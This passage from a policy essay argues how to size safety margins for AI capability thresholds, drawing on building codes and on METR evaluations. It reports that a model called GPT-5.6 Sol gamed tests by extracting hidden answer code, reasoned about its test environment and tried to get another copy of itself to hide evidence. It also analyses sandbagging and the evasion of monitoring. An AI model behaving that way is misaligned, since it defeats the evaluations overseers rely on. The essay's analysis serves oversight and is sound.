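The results for GPT-5.6 Sol also show that a model can distort the measurement by exploiting faults in the tests. It did so more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR had counted these attempts as successes, the estimate would have been more than 270 hours instead of 11.3. With an s of 0.5, the probability of a random error that large is less than one in a billion. METR does not consider any of the figures robust, though other evidence convinced it that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

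### A limit that a model may already have passed

Measurement error mattered in practice for Anthropic's limit on AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the rule in the company's July 2026 policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

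METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

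The interval gives an s of about 0.16, which is better than either test in the example. But treating the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale still gives a nearly 40 per cent chance that the true rate was above two. This assumes that METR and Anthropic's policy use the same starting rate, which may not be exactly true.

Anthropic would have had to act at a measured rate of about 1.4 to keep the chance of a miss to 1 per cent, and at 1.1 to keep it to 0.01 per cent. Ordinary variation in the pace of research could easily produce a reading of 1.1. A limit of twice the normal rate leaves very little room for a margin that grows with severity. The company would need a more precise measure or have to accept many false alarms.

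But a model can pass a limit while the danger is still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic set that threshold well below the real danger, the limit already includes part of the margin, and adding another large one could be wasteful.

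### Reasons to grade the margin

The published proposals mostly base margins on uncertainty, so the argument for basing them on severity has to draw on structural engineering. The simplest reason is that failing to notice a crossed limit does more harm when the consequences are more severe. This reason holds while companies define their tiers by capability alone, but it no longer applies if they set limits by expected harm, which already accounts for severity.

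Irreversibility is another reason for larger margins. After the hospital collapses of 1971, California changed its rules and engineers could rebuild, but a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. Raman and colleagues consider a margin especially necessary for models with downloadable weights. They also recommend setting some thresholds without counting on safeguards, since users can remove them.

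Irreversible harm also makes it harder to learn the right margin. If a margin against minor fraud is too small, the company will see minor frauds and can correct it, but it may get no such warning before a margin against an engineered pandemic fails. In principle, irreversibility is part of the loss and so belongs in the limit. But including it there requires an estimate of the loss, which companies have not published, and a larger margin is a reasonable substitute in the meantime.

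The best argument for larger margins on graver dangers is that the evidence is often weakest for the worst outcomes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports scarcer data for biological risks than for cyber risks, and lacks expert estimates of how much a model would help at each stage of an attack. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives particular weight to precaution where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment. If s is 0.62 for the graver danger and 0.35 for the lesser one, the graver danger needs nearly twice the margin for the same 1 per cent chance of a miss. This is not double counting, because the margin grows with the error, not the harm.

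### Objections and replies

Engineers have agreed on dispersions for steel and snow, but AI developers have no agreed value of s. METR's figures for a single model range from 0.53 to 1.73, depending on how one treats cheating. Under a 0.01 per cent standard, that changes the margin from 7 to 620. A company could choose whichever treatment allowed it to continue. A regulator could limit this choice by prescribing the scoring rule and a minimum value of s, much as ASCE 7 sets one dispersion for very different buildings. The minimum would be partly a convention, but it would be public and the same for everyone.

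The objection that nobody has measured how margins affect failures is harder to answer. A developer would need about 300 assessments without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was below 1 per cent, and about 30,000 to show that it was below 0.01 per cent. METR does not even report the task length at which a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time, because that would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones.

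Code committees also adopted the importance factor for hospitals without measuring its effect, and it later proved weaker than intended in FEMA's simulations. Developers could at least compare each assessment with what people later found the model could do. After a few dozen models, they would have a fair estimate of s, but not of the extreme errors that matter most. That remaining uncertainty favours a modest difference between tiers. For example, going from a nominal 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the margin from 3.2 to 4.7 when s is 0.5, and a larger difference would depend on the shape of the curve further out.

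Larger margins also delay development. A company that stops four months early may lose its position to a less careful rival, and people would wait longer for medical and other benefits. The JCSS accepts a similar argument for buildings and sets lower targets where the coefficient of variation exceeds 40 per cent. An s of 0.53 is well above that level. However, the JCSS advice concerns buildings that owners can replace, and a developer can often reduce s through better testing, whereas testing can't reduce the variability of earthquakes. Competition is a reason to apply the same margin to every developer, so that none is put at a disadvantage.

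If the higher tier requires a larger margin, a company has a reason to argue that its model belongs in the lower one. In the example with the worse test, the classification makes a difference of four months. The boundary between known and novel biological weapons depends on expert judgment, so a company can argue for the lower tier without being dishonest. Building owners have the same incentive, but a public authority can reject their classification. A similar check on AI companies would help. Increasing the margin in several small steps instead of one large one would also help, because less would depend on each classification.

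The most serious objection is that attackers and capable models do not behave like random loads, such as snow on a roof. An attacker searches for a request that gets past the safeguards and can then share it, so a safeguard that stops 9,999 out of 10,000 random attempts may offer little protection. A model can also behave differently if it recognises a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also reported that the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of its misbehaviour.

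How much this weakens the case for a margin depends on how wrong the results are. The table uses the example with s = 0.5 and adds a 1 in 100 chance that the model makes itself appear weaker than it is.

| What the model does in that case | Chance of a miss, margin of 3.20 | Chance of a miss, margin of 6.42 | Chance divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the error is only random | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
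| Makes its ability appear a third as large | 1.4% | 0.07% | 19 |
| Hides its ability completely | 2% | 1% | 2 |

Doubling the margin helps a great deal if a model hides part of its ability, but very little if it hides all of it. Extra strength in a building likewise protects much better against modest design mistakes than against gross ones. Graded margins are therefore still worth using, but they cannot be the main protection against a model that deliberately deceives its testers.

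### When nothing can be rebuilt

The building rules are least useful for the worst AI risks. The JCSS targets assume that owners rebuild, and they do not cover extreme losses. As Köhler explains, ISO 2394 recommends partial factors only for usual situations, reliability calculations where the uncertainties are unusual, and a full risk analysis where both the uncertainties and the consequences are exceptional. An AI model that could help start a pandemic is clearly in the last group, so applying a factor such as 1.1 or 1.5 from a building code to it would be a mistake.

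The theory of the best margin also works poorly for permanent losses. Köhler's formulas count each cost in proportion to its size, so only the average consequence matters. This is reasonable for a society that builds thousands of structures and replaces the ones that fail. But if one failure ends a stream of benefits for good, the loss is worth 20 years of benefits at an interest rate of 5 per cent and 50 years at 2 per cent, so the margin depends heavily on the rate chosen. If we don't discount the lives of future people at all, the loss may have no upper bound, and the formulas no longer give a sensible margin.

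The relationship between margin and uncertainty transfers to AI more easily, because for any chosen chance of a miss, a less reliable test needs a larger margin, whatever it measures. Sorting by consequence is also useful, as long as regulators use the classes to decide how thoroughly a model must be examined and not just how large a factor to apply. The Eurocodes already treat CC4, their most extreme class, this way.

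### A fixed margin, stronger checks or a ban

A fixed margin is the simplest alternative. It gives companies no reason to argue about tiers, and outsiders can easily see whether a company has reduced it. But its protection depends heavily on the quality of the test. If a factor of six has to cover only test error, the chance of a miss is about 1 in 6,000 when s is 0.5 and 1 in 27 when s is 1. When s is 0.2, a miss is practically impossible and most of the margin is wasted. A fixed margin would therefore protect least against dangers that are hard to measure, which may include the worst ones. It seems better to fix the chance of a miss and let the margin vary with s.

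Regulators could instead require stronger independent checks in the higher tiers, as aviation does for software. Such checks can reduce both ordinary test error and the chance that a model or company hides something, but they require good access. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot show whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. The European Code of Practice gives outside evaluators some of this access after release. Companies must normally let them use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and read its reasoning. Companies also usually may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

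Outside evaluators still depend on the companies they evaluate. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Its later study of Anthropic went much deeper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster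 and so increase the danger.

That concern is reasonable, and a regulator with full access could address it without publishing the details. Stronger checks at higher tiers then look more valuable than larger margins, because they also work against hidden abilities. Without such a regulator, the public has to trust both the evaluator and the company, and a visible margin is useful because outsiders can check it.

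The strictest option is a ban above a certain class, which the JCSS allows for where a structure's failure would have extreme consequences. For AI, a ban makes most sense where the loss would be permanent and nobody can estimate its probability even roughly. A ban avoids the need to decide how much risk of an unlimited loss is acceptable. But it is also a limit, so someone still has to use the same uncertain tests to determine when a model is approaching it. If developers may work right up to the forbidden level as measured, a model that is really at that level has about an even chance of passing a test whose only error is random. A ban therefore needs a margin too. It also needs the most independent testing, because a company loses the most if its model lands in a forbidden class.
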